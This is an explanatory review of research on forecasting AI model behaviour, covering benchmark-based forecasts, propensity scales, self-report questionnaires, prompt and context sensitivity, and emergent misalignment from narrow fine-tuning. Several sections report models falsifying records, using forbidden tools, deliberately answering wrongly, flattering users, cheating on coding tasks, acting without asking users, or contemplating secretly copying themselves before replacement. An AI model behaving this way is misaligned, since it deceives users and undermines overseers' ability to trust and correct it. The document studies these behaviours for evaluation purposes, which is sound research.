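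In exchange, the forecaster has to know what the target task demands. The text of an exam question is enough to work this out. The clinic would have to collect a sample of patients' messages, with the records and instructions that would accompany them, and grade the demands of each one. An agent's task is harder to grade in advance, because it may be impossible to tell from the opening instructions what will happen twenty steps later. The rubrics also cover only the skill and knowledge a task requires. They have no scale for the deadlines and threatened losses that changed the ranking of models on PropensityBench, although Zhou and colleagues suggest adding propensities.

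Microsoft reports that the forecasts are about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. These models answered 71% and 68% of the questions correctly in the 2025 study, so a forecaster who always predicted success would have been right about 70% of the time. The forecasts are also mainly relevant to question (b). A classifier can get a high AUROC for one model by learning which questions are hard for every model, which would not help a buyer choose between two models.

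### How new the held-out tasks are

A forecast for a held-out question is less impressive if the training data include hundreds of similar ones. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by holding out questions at random, by whole task, and by whole benchmark. They also compared predictions based on the demand levels with those of two methods that use the question's text. One fine-tuned a language model to predict success, and the other used word embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers reflecting the meanings of its words. The figures are average AUROCs over 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

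| What the researchers held out | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The embeddings did nearly as well as the rubrics on randomly held-out questions but no better than guessing on new benchmarks. The classifier had probably learned to recognise which benchmark a question came from and how well the model usually did on it. Holding out only random questions would not have revealed the failure on new benchmarks.

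Forecasts from the demand levels lost less accuracy, but their AUROC still fell considerably, from 0.84 to 0.75. If half the answers are right and the forecasts follow bell curves, the correlation between forecast and outcome fell from about 0.57 to about 0.43, and the share of variance explained fell from a third to less than a fifth. The drop was larger for models that reason at length before they answer. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

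Zhou and colleagues attribute their weaker forecasts for new benchmarks to gaps in their data. Their 20 benchmarks do not contain every combination of demands, and they expect broader coverage to make these forecasts as good as those for familiar benchmarks. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but a deployed system's tasks could differ from all 20 benchmarks by more than the benchmarks differ from one another. The benchmarks consist of questions whose answers a grader can mark, with little interaction and no tools.

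The objection also applies to Blandfort and Pawar's study. An analyst who read a model's record in other conditions predicted its sycophancy with a correlation of 0.45 and its reward hacking with a correlation of 0.55. But in both tests, the held-out conditions were other academic subjects in the same format. It is much easier to predict how often a model will abandon a correct answer in chemistry from how often it does so in physics than to predict whether it will flatter the founder of a failing company.

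### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

Item response theory assumes that more of an ability never hurts. Propensities can fail in both directions, as in the gamble between a certain $10 and two riskier prizes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item an "ideal band" with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity. The first σ approaches 0 when the propensity is too weak for the item, and the second approaches 0 when it is too strong. The factor A raises the curve so that a model in the middle of the band always succeeds. A further adjustment makes the curve steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the chance of success near 50% at the two limits. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second σ becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for abilities.

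For the gamble, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues draw a band from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a = 1 before the adjustment, a model at −1 always picks the best option, a model at 1 does so 54% of the time, and a model at 2 does so 17% of the time. The width of the band represents how much bias a model can have and still tend to choose correctly. For example, a model that slightly prefers red things and must choose the pot with more money may choose wrongly when a red pot holds $100 and a blue one $101, but it should choose correctly when the blue pot holds $200.

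The test of the scale used about 250 easy questions for each of four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 set the band for each question according to a rubric. Twelve models then answered the questions under system prompts that pushed each propensity to one of seven levels. The estimates of θ, the measure of propensity, correlated with the prompted levels at 0.9 or higher for most combinations of model and propensity, though some correlations were lower, such as 0.60 for GPT-4o on introversion. The scale can therefore detect a tendency of known direction and size, at least when the tendency comes from an instruction.

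The forecasts used a different set of 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half the passages contained the answer. For the rest, the model had to say that the question was unanswerable, so models lost marks for declining too often as well as for answering too often. A classifier using ADeLe's 18 demand levels predicted individual answers with an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69, depending on how the system prompt biased the model. Adding each question's rating for answering beyond one's knowledge raised the average by about 0.02.

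Romero-Alvarado and colleagues repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity. When the training data included other questions from the same benchmarks, the propensity ratings raised the AUROC by 0.0015, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the classifier had to predict results on a benchmark left out of its training data, the ratings raised the AUROC by 0.019, and 10 of the 12 models showed a gain. A gain of 0.019 means that, out of 100 pairs of one success and one failure, the classifier would put about two more in the right order.

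The improvement is small, but it comes where a buyer would most want it. The classifier's inputs describe the questions, so the improvement shows only that it helps to know which propensities a question calls for. A direct test of the theory would use a model's θ from one set of questions to forecast its results on another. The classifier also predicted whether the model answered correctly, which is different from predicting whether an agent will deceive a customer.

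### Broad traits and specific intentions

Asking a model how it would behave takes much less work than building rubrics or scenarios. Research on people suggests that the question should be about as specific as the behaviour it is meant to predict. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews in which broad personality traits rarely correlate above about 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while people's stated intentions to do a particular thing correlate at about 0.47 with doing it.

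The researchers gave 11 models both kinds of questionnaire and four tasks: a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of sycophancy, a test of honesty about confidence, and a word-sorting test of implicit bias. The broad questionnaire measured the Big Five, the standard set of general traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The specific one covered attitudes and intentions towards the behaviour in the coming task. For the card game, it asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully, while the broad one might ask whether the model is cautious.

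Kocielnik and colleagues tested each model under 54 variations of the set-up, changing the system prompt, the randomness of the model's output and the version of the questionnaire. They then correlated each model's questionnaire answers with its behaviour across these variations. The correlations therefore indicate whether a model's behaviour changes when its description of itself changes, but they do not compare one model with another.

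On the first three tasks, no Big Five trait had an average correlation with behaviour above 0.07. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and two of those were in the wrong direction. The specific questionnaire predicted behaviour much better when the model answered it just before the task, in the same conversation.

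| Task | Specific questionnaire, same conversation | Specific questionnaire, separate conversation | Agreement of the behaviour itself between the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

A buyer who questions a model before deploying it is in the situation shown in the middle column, where the correlation for sycophancy disappears. The last column suggests that the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour it was supposed to predict, because a variation that made a model more sycophantic after the questionnaire did not do so in a fresh conversation. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their answers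 more stable but did not restore the link to behaviour in any of the other nine models.

For implicit bias, the correlation was strong but negative in both set-ups. The more firmly a model stated that it would sort words without bias, the more its sorting followed stereotypes. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this from research on people who try to suppress their biases. Someone could use the questionnaire to make forecasts if they knew about this reversal, but taking the answers at face value would lead them to predict the opposite of what the model does.

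Asking a more specific question can improve a model's forecasts of its own behaviour without drawing on self-knowledge. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, models given only a description of the situation often predicted that they would not misbehave at all. Llama 3.3 70B forecast that it would give in to pushback 0% of the time in every academic subject. Showing models the exact test items raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.24. But the correlation was 0.28 when models were shown the same items and asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, and 0.35 for the average of other models' forecasts about themselves. The extra detail seems to have helped models reason about the situation, but to have revealed little about the particular model.

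Naming the model changed the level of its forecasts. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of forecast they had practised but did not improve broadly on other kinds, and the training changed the behaviour they were learning to forecast.

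*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, tested models' self-reports against behaviour that matched the questions in content. The researchers started from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They turned 161 of the statements into advice that a chatbot might give, and had a language model write 16 situational judgment tests for each. Each test describes a dilemma with two possible actions, one in line with the statement and one against it. In one test, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and has not yet checked their savings or work schedule. Three people reviewed every test, and the researchers kept the 2,357 that all three agreed captured the statement.

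The 25 models answered in their own words, and another model judged which action each had recommended. Taubenfeld and colleagues also had the models rate how much they agreed with the reworded statements, and compared these ratings with the recommendations. They limited this comparison to dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of human raters agreed, so that a model could not do well just by knowing the accepted answer. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

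That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the midpoint of a seven-point scale need not correspond to 50% of dilemmas. The rankings are better evidence. Models with higher self-ratings on a trait often did not show more of it in their recommendations. Both measures were averages over many statements or dilemmas, so most of the noise should have cancelled, and the disagreement cannot be explained by one measure being broader than the other.

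Matching the breadth of the predictor to that of the behaviour being predicted is therefore more promising for tests of behaviour than for questionnaires. In the invented suite of mostly conversations, the five agent tasks alone predicted a new agent task far better than the conversations did. A company planning to deploy an agent could likewise predict its behaviour from only the agent tasks in a published benchmark, if the benchmark's developers release the results for each scenario.

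## Experiments that change one detail of the situation

Even the agent tasks in a published benchmark differ from a company's own task in many details, such as the wording of the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and what happens when a tool fails. Researchers can find out which details matter by keeping the model fixed and changing one detail at a time. If behaviour stays the same, a test in one setting is good evidence about its variants, but if behaviour changes a lot, each variant may need its own test.

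### Rewording the prompt

In July 2026, a small team reported testing 14 models on honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. They started from seven prompts and used GPT-4o mini to write 26 kinds of variation, from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone. They ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, to compare the effect of rewording with the ordinary differences between runs.

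On the sycophancy test, rewording the prompt changed almost every model's score more than repeating the same prompt did. The evidence was weaker on the other two tests, and the direction of the changes differed from model to model. Only presenting a request as hypothetical had a consistent effect, making models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones. The team did not report whether the models kept their rank order, and it did too few runs to show this reliably. Each model's honesty rate under a given rewording came from only eight runs, so a rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

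Studies of capability tests show more clearly how rewording affects rankings. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), 28 of 34 models did worse on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, but models largely kept their order. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, a typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompt wordings, while the 15 models' scores spanned 0.242. Yet some models shifted by as many as seven places. If the scores had been evenly spread, they would have been only 0.017 apart, and those in the middle were closer than that. Rewording seldom makes a weak model look better than a strong one, but it easily reorders models that are nearly equal.

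Rankings are also more stable on some tests than on others. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models under five prompt wordings in evaluations that use a language model as the judge. On a reading-comprehension test, rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, and one model's rank ranged from first to last. On MT-Bench, the ranking was the same under all five wordings.

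### Tasks that a model has mastered

Wording might matter less once a task is easy for a model. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question under 24 configurations that kept its meaning. Some configurations paraphrased the question, and others changed the worked examples in the prompt, added random characters or altered the randomness of the output. They counted a model as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

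On IMDB, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time. They gave the same answer in all 24 configurations on 81% to 94% of the questions. If errors occurred independently in each configuration, that share would have been 33% to 54%. Across all combinations of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from mastering a task and is not primarily a trait of the model.

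Item response theory gives a reason to expect the same rewording to affect some models more than others. Suppose a rewording makes a question one unit harder, and the discrimination parameter a is 1. A model whose ability is four units above the question's original difficulty drops from a 98% chance of success to 95%, while a model whose ability matches that difficulty drops from 50% to 27%.

The figure of 92.4% covers datasets ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science, so it probably reflects the gap between easy and hard datasets more than differences between models. Models with nearly equal accuracy can still differ in robustness. On BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored one point apart, but gpt-oss-120b gave fully consistent answers on 78% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56%.

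All of these datasets test capabilities, and the study excluded closed models and tool use. It is an open question whether the result extends to propensities. It might in part, because under the same formula a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs has as much margin as one that answers 99% of questions correctly. But many propensity tests have no right answer for a model to master, whereas a factual question has the same right answer however it is phrased, and more capable models find it more often.

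Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave models the same personality questionnaires with the questions in 250 different orders (*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*). Larger models answered more consistently, but even the answers of those with over 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. Letting models reason before they answered generally increased the variation. The questionnaires record how models describe themselves, but their behaviour may be more or less stable than those descriptions.

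### Adding irrelevant text

Some experiments have found that people become more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful when they hear a lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in language models by placing an irrelevant text or image before a moral question. The text might describe a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell.

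They tested the 30 texts on three small open models and GPT-4.1, pairing each text with 1,367 dilemmas and with questions from two other datasets. They also tried 30 images on three models. For most measurements, they read each answer's probability directly from the model instead of sampling answers many times.

In dilemmas where both actions broke some moral rule, the added text moved the probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. The shifts were generally smaller where one action was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. This fits the idea that models are more robust when they have a large margin. Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. Its probability of choosing the right action in clear cases fell by 30 points on average after an unpleasant text. Almost any added text was enough to cause most of that fall, since unpleasant texts lowered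 the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did.

Tone mattered more when the models judged other people's everyday behaviour. Unpleasant text raised Gemma 3 4B's probability of calling an action wrong by 48 points compared with no text, and by 53 points compared with neutral text. On longer stories from an internet forum, the shifts still reached 28 points, but their direction varied by model. Shaw and colleagues do not report whether the models kept their rank order. The effects were smaller for GPT-4.1 than for the small models, so the largest figures may not apply to frontier models.

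### Adding one relevant sentence

A sentence that gives the model a reason to misbehave can have a much larger effect. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which three harmful actions had already taken place. In one, a student has joined a chat to get leaked exam material, paid for it and used it to revise. A classmate then asks whether the student will keep using it. The model can tell the instructor, ask the integrity office for a ruling, quietly carry on or share answers with friends. Each model faced every scenario once with a neutral prompt and once with an extra sentence about staying consistent with the earlier actions.

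The average rate of unsafe choices rose from 19% to 76%. It rose for every model, by between 3 and 98 percentage points. The six models that never made an unsafe choice under the neutral prompt varied widely in how they responded to the extra sentence.

| Model | Unsafe choices, neutral prompt | Unsafe choices, extra sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
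| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |

The paper does not report a rank correlation between the two conditions, but the correlation calculated from its published rates is 0.36 across all 17 models, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.72. Among the 11 models that made at least one unsafe choice under the neutral prompt, the correlation is 0.73. The neutral test was therefore somewhat useful for ranking these 11 models, but it could not rank the other six, which all had perfect scores.

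The extra sentence had little effect by itself. When the three earlier actions were safe, no model chose unsafely in more than 8% of scenarios. The number of harmful actions needed to change a model's behaviour varied between models. With one harmful action and two safe ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose unsafely in 100% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 in 44% and GPT-5.5 in at most 3%. With three harmful actions, all three models did so in at least 95%. An evaluator who tested only with three harmful actions would have thought the models equally vulnerable.

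Haiku also chose unsafe actions in some scenarios despite its low average. In one about a hospital-style cover-up of infections, 16 of the 17 models, including Haiku, chose an unsafe action.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because each model answered each scenario only once per condition. Opus 4.7 chose unsafely in 91% of scenarios in the main test, but about 70% in a later test that also used three harmful actions. Changing the order of the four options cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate under the neutral prompt from 76% to 47%.

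### Conditions that push in the same direction

Evaluators cannot test every possible change, so it would help to know which kinds generally make misbehaviour more likely. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, looked for such patterns in seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They studied three kinds of rule-breaking: falsifying records, using a tool the prompt warns against, and deliberately answering questions wrongly. They planned 39,165 runs, three for each combination of model, task and condition.

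The groups of conditions come from a framework that criminologists use to explain fraud. Some conditions gave the model a justification for breaking the rule or an opportunity to break it, while others put it under pressure by changing what it or someone else stood to gain. The table counts combinations of model and scenario.

| Change in the situation | Rule-breaking rose | No change | Rule-breaking fell |
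|---|---|---|---|
| An internal reporting rule conflicts with the facts | 18 | 17 | 0 |
| The permitted tool fails for good, not just temporarily | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| The prompt mentions an incentive | 7 | 12 | 16 |
| The prompt states a preferred outcome | 16 | 10 | 9 |

The conflicting reporting rule raised the average rate of falsified records from 1.2% to 24.8%. In the third kind of task, the prompt instructed models to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer could help someone do harm. With this instruction, all seven models' accuracy fell by 20 to 39 percentage points on hazardous questions and by less than 4 points on harmless ones. The prompt supplied the justification in both cases, so the results may partly reflect how readily models follow instructions.

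The effect of pressure depended on the scenario. Stating a preferred outcome raised the falsification rate from 37.5% to 45.3% for medical claims, but lowered it from 88.7% to 81.5% for album sales. This may not conflict with PropensityBench, where misuse rose sharply under pressure. The permitted tool in PropensityBench never worked, and Qi and colleagues found that a permanently broken tool can raise misuse without added pressure. Their tests of pressure on forbidden tool use also relied on short passages of text, with at most six runs on each side of a comparison, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

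The same change in a situation can shift models' behaviour in the same direction but by very different amounts. In the cybersecurity scenario, DeepSeek V4 Flash never used the forbidden tool when the permitted one was only delayed, but used it in 42 of 102 runs when the permitted one had failed permanently. Three other models often went straight to the forbidden tool in both conditions. An evaluator who tested only the delay would have given DeepSeek V4 Flash a perfect score. Qi and colleagues do not report how the conditions changed the models' rank order.

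### Using a pilot to find the details that matter

An evaluator can run a small pilot that varies several details together, then use generalizability theory to estimate how much each detail contributes to the variation in scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* does this for MMLU and for AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which language models judge the responses.

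| Source of variance in the average score | MMLU | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 80% | 21% |
| Choice of model (MMLU) or judge (AILuminate) | 7% | 44% |
| Interaction of items with models or judges | 11% | 17% |
| Prompt wording | 3% | under 0.5% |
| Interaction of wording with judges | – | 12% |
| Repeated runs | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |

The percentages describe the average score. Repeated runs contribute little because averaging over hundreds of answers removes most of their noise, but a single answer can still vary a good deal from run to run. For AILuminate, "wording" refers to the wording of the judges' instructions. The judges scored a fixed set of responses, so the tiny share for wording is not evidence that the tested models would respond the same way to reworded requests.

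The share attributed to wording also depends on which rewordings the evaluator accepts as equivalent. The MMLU analysis covers four prompts, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across them. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to many incomplete answers. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share attributed to wording from 3% to 70%.

An evaluator can use these shares to decide where to add tests. For MMLU, differences between questions within a subject make up 72% of the variance. Doubling the number of questions would halve that part and reduce the standard error by about 20%, while doubling the number of wordings would reduce the standard error by less than 1%.

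A simulation in the paper used the results of a 30-question MMLU pilot to plan the remaining tests. The plan was to add new questions until all 200 had been used, and only then to add new wordings. Asking each question three times instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. For AILuminate, adding judges was the most efficient way to reduce error. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, and using all 120 combinations of judge, wording and repeat cut it by only another 5%.

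A company interested in one situation can use the same method, provided its pilot varies whatever will vary in deployment. The clinic could take 30 patients' messages, test them with a few versions of its instructions, and repeat each combination. If most of the variance came from the messages, the clinic would need to test more of them. If most came from the instructions, it should settle on their final wording before testing further.

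### Describing a choice and making it

Many of these experiments asked a model to pick an action from a list or to judge a short description, a format that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distrust as evidence about agents. In one of their examples, a model answers a questionnaire about whether it would secretly copy itself before its developer replaces it, while a working agent would learn about the replacement from an email, among lunch plans and a fire-safety policy. The agent may also have a memory of earlier sessions and a scaffold that prompts it to plan, both of which change how it decides.

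They cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks. They also consider prompt sensitivity a problem, because if a model gives different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer must be a wrong prediction of what it would do there.

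A test can predict behaviour in a situation it does not resemble, as long as results in the two correlate. *DelegationBench* (2026) provides data on whether they do. Models first judged proposed actions in 48 scenarios, and could answer that the agent should ask the user before going ahead. They then received the same scenarios as tasks to complete with tools.

Every model tended to call the proposed tool more often in the scenarios where it more often approved of the action, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.75. The descriptions were therefore informative on question (b), in which situations a given model is most likely to act without asking. They did worse on the other two questions. Every model asked the user less often when acting than its judgments implied, and ranking the models by their judgments gave a different order from ranking them by tool calls. The cause of the gap is unclear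 because the two set-ups differed in several ways, including the response format and whether the prompt mentioned permission.

This evidence supports using described scenarios to look for risky situations, but not to choose between models or to estimate how often an agent will misbehave. It also limits what we can conclude from the most dramatic figures, such as Sonnet's 98%. That figure is how often Sonnet picked an unsafe option from a list, and Rodríguez Salgado did not test whether models would carry out those actions. The experiments with forbidden tools are better evidence about agents, though the tools were simulated.

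Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that a questionnaire may be valid for narrow risks in a system that only chats. For agents, they propose checking the questionnaire against models known to have a harmful tendency, including some trained to have it, under a range of scaffolds and situations.

### Common shifts and changed rankings

In *DelegationBench*, all the models asked less often when they moved from judging to acting, which accounts for part of the change. The rest differed between models (a model-by-situation interaction), and only this part can change their ranking.

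Suppose model B misbehaves more often than model A by a gap g, and a change in the situation then raises their rates by d_B and d_A. The models swap places if

d_A − d_B > g

Any change that two models' scores share leaves the gap between them the same. Their ranking reverses only if the scores change by different amounts, and the closer the scores were at the start, the smaller that difference has to be. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in models' writing, therefore compares prompt wordings by both the rank correlation between models' scores and the average change in a score. Both can be high if all the scores shift by a similar amount.

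In Rodríguez Salgado's data, the extra sentence raised the models' rates by an average of 57 percentage points. The rises had a standard deviation of 30 points, compared with 23 points for the original rates. The original ranking was such a poor guide because the models differed more in how they responded to the extra sentence than in how they had behaved without it.

Unequal changes in percentage points can also arise because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100. On the log-odds scale used in item response theory, a shift of three units would take one model from 5% to 51% and another from 95% to 99.7%. But an equal shift on that scale can never reverse the order of two models. With the extra sentence, GPT-5.4 nano went from 4% to 7%, while Sonnet 4.6 went from 0% to 98% and overtook it, so the two models must have responded differently.

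An evaluator can check for such differences by running several models in both the original and the changed setting. If their scores shift by similar amounts, the average shift is a reasonable correction for a new model tested only in the original setting. Otherwise, the evaluator has to run the new model in the changed setting too.

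## Experiments that change the model and look for effects across situations

Researchers can also keep the situations fixed and change the model. Petrova and Burden's general factor could exist only because developers train many separate behaviours at once. If the behaviours instead share an internal cause, training that alters one should also shift others it did not target.

### Narrow training with broad effects

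In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The new model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Its measured size depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% were on 48 questions fixed in advance.

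Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on a deception test and 13.4 points on their own set of 240 prompts. They also trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only two were significantly more misaligned after the insecure code in each of two training runs. The models that did become misaligned had, on average, learned 93% of the coding task first, so a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

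In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, such as insecure code, wrong advice about cars and wrong answers in mathematics. They measured eight behaviours before and after, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and left out test items on the training subject. They express each change as a share of the most a model could have worsened, so a rise in bad behaviour from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average change was 0.23, compared with −0.02 for control models trained on good answers, in nearly all cases to the same prompts.

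The eight behaviours tended to change together. One principal component explained 77.5% of the variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.74 between behaviours. Some of this agreement probably reflects how strongly the training affected each model, since a model that training barely alters will show almost no change in any of the eight behaviours. The average change ranged from 0.57 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, and the fine-tuning method adjusts only some of the Qwen model's components.

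Models with the same overall rate of misalignment could still be misaligned in different ways. Among pairs with identical rates on Betley's eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. It is also hard to predict which models are susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only in models above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size, but they tested no models that large.

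### The Assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a hypothesis from Anthropic that would explain these results. A language model first learns to predict text, and to do this well it has to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. Training the model on an answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

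The reasoning resembles Bayesian updating, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 1% on a malicious Assistant and 99% on a conscientious one. A malicious coder slips in a vulnerability half the time and a conscientious one does so 1% of the time. After one insecure answer, the weight on malice is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.34

A malicious character would also give harmful medical advice, so the change affects answers unrelated to code. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it and the weight would have stayed at 1%. Consistent with this, Betley and colleagues also found that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the insecure code as material for a security course.

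On this hypothesis, the model effect, or general tendency, would come from the Assistant's character. As evidence, Marks and colleagues cite an internal feature of GPT-4o that is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and increases misaligned behaviour when strengthened. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the hypothesis explains.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for a common cause of misaligned behaviour across subjects in Qwen2.5 14B. Nadaf ran identical answers through the model after prompts describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and compared the model's internal activations. The directions of the differences overlapped across four unrelated subjects far more than chance would produce. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking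 random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The result of adding the directions is better evidence of a common cause, because blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour that could have spread to other subjects.

If a behaviour spreads through the Assistant's character, a model should generalise more from training in its usual role than from training in another role. Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) with 120 fine-tuned models, covering four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two base models. They measured narrowness as the rate of a behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. The further the training prompt moved the model's activations from their default state, the narrower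 the behaviour stayed, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. When they trained a playful persona to answer like the default one before teaching it sycophancy, the sycophancy's narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points.

### Turning traits up and down

Researchers can also alter an internal feature while a model is running, without further training. Zhang, Wang and Su did this in *From Representations to Behaviors* (July 2026) for the Big Five personality traits, using a single model with 8 billion parameters. For each trait, they ran 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situations through the model and searched for features that were active for one reaction but not the other. They then increased or decreased one feature per trait and gave the model a separate set of situations in which a user asks for advice. The table shows how often the model picked the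 option typical of someone high on the trait.

| Trait | Feature pushed down | No change | Feature pushed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% |
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |

The model still gave usable answers at least 94% of the time. On a test of social skills, the same changes brought both gains and losses. For instance, increasing extraversion improved expressive skill but made the model worse at managing details.

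Results from one small model are weak evidence about frontier systems. The scores are also averages over many situations, so the 21-point rise for extraversion could reflect a moderate shift in all of them or a large shift in a minority. And even if researchers can change behaviour by manipulating a feature, ordinary models may differ from one another for other reasons.

### Rewarding good behaviour

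Good behaviour seems to spread too. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reports experiments at OpenAI with reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens the model's answers that earn a high reward. The researchers replaced 5% of the usual training data with realistic conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

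The first model did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines. Jagadeesh and colleagues then made the training less similar to the tests by using only health conversations for the 5%. This model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, it scored 40.0% for not cheating, compared with 13.6% for the comparison model.

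Rewarding general helpfulness on the multi-domain conversations produced no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, so the effect depended on what the training rewarded, not only on the topics. The beneficial training made the model refuse more often on the alignment evaluations, in 23.9% of cases compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. But where both models answered, the model with the beneficial training still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

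Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real users. The average gain on these was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The effect therefore extends to realistic conversations, but is about a third as large there. The two groups of tests may also differ in other ways, such as how much room they leave for improvement.

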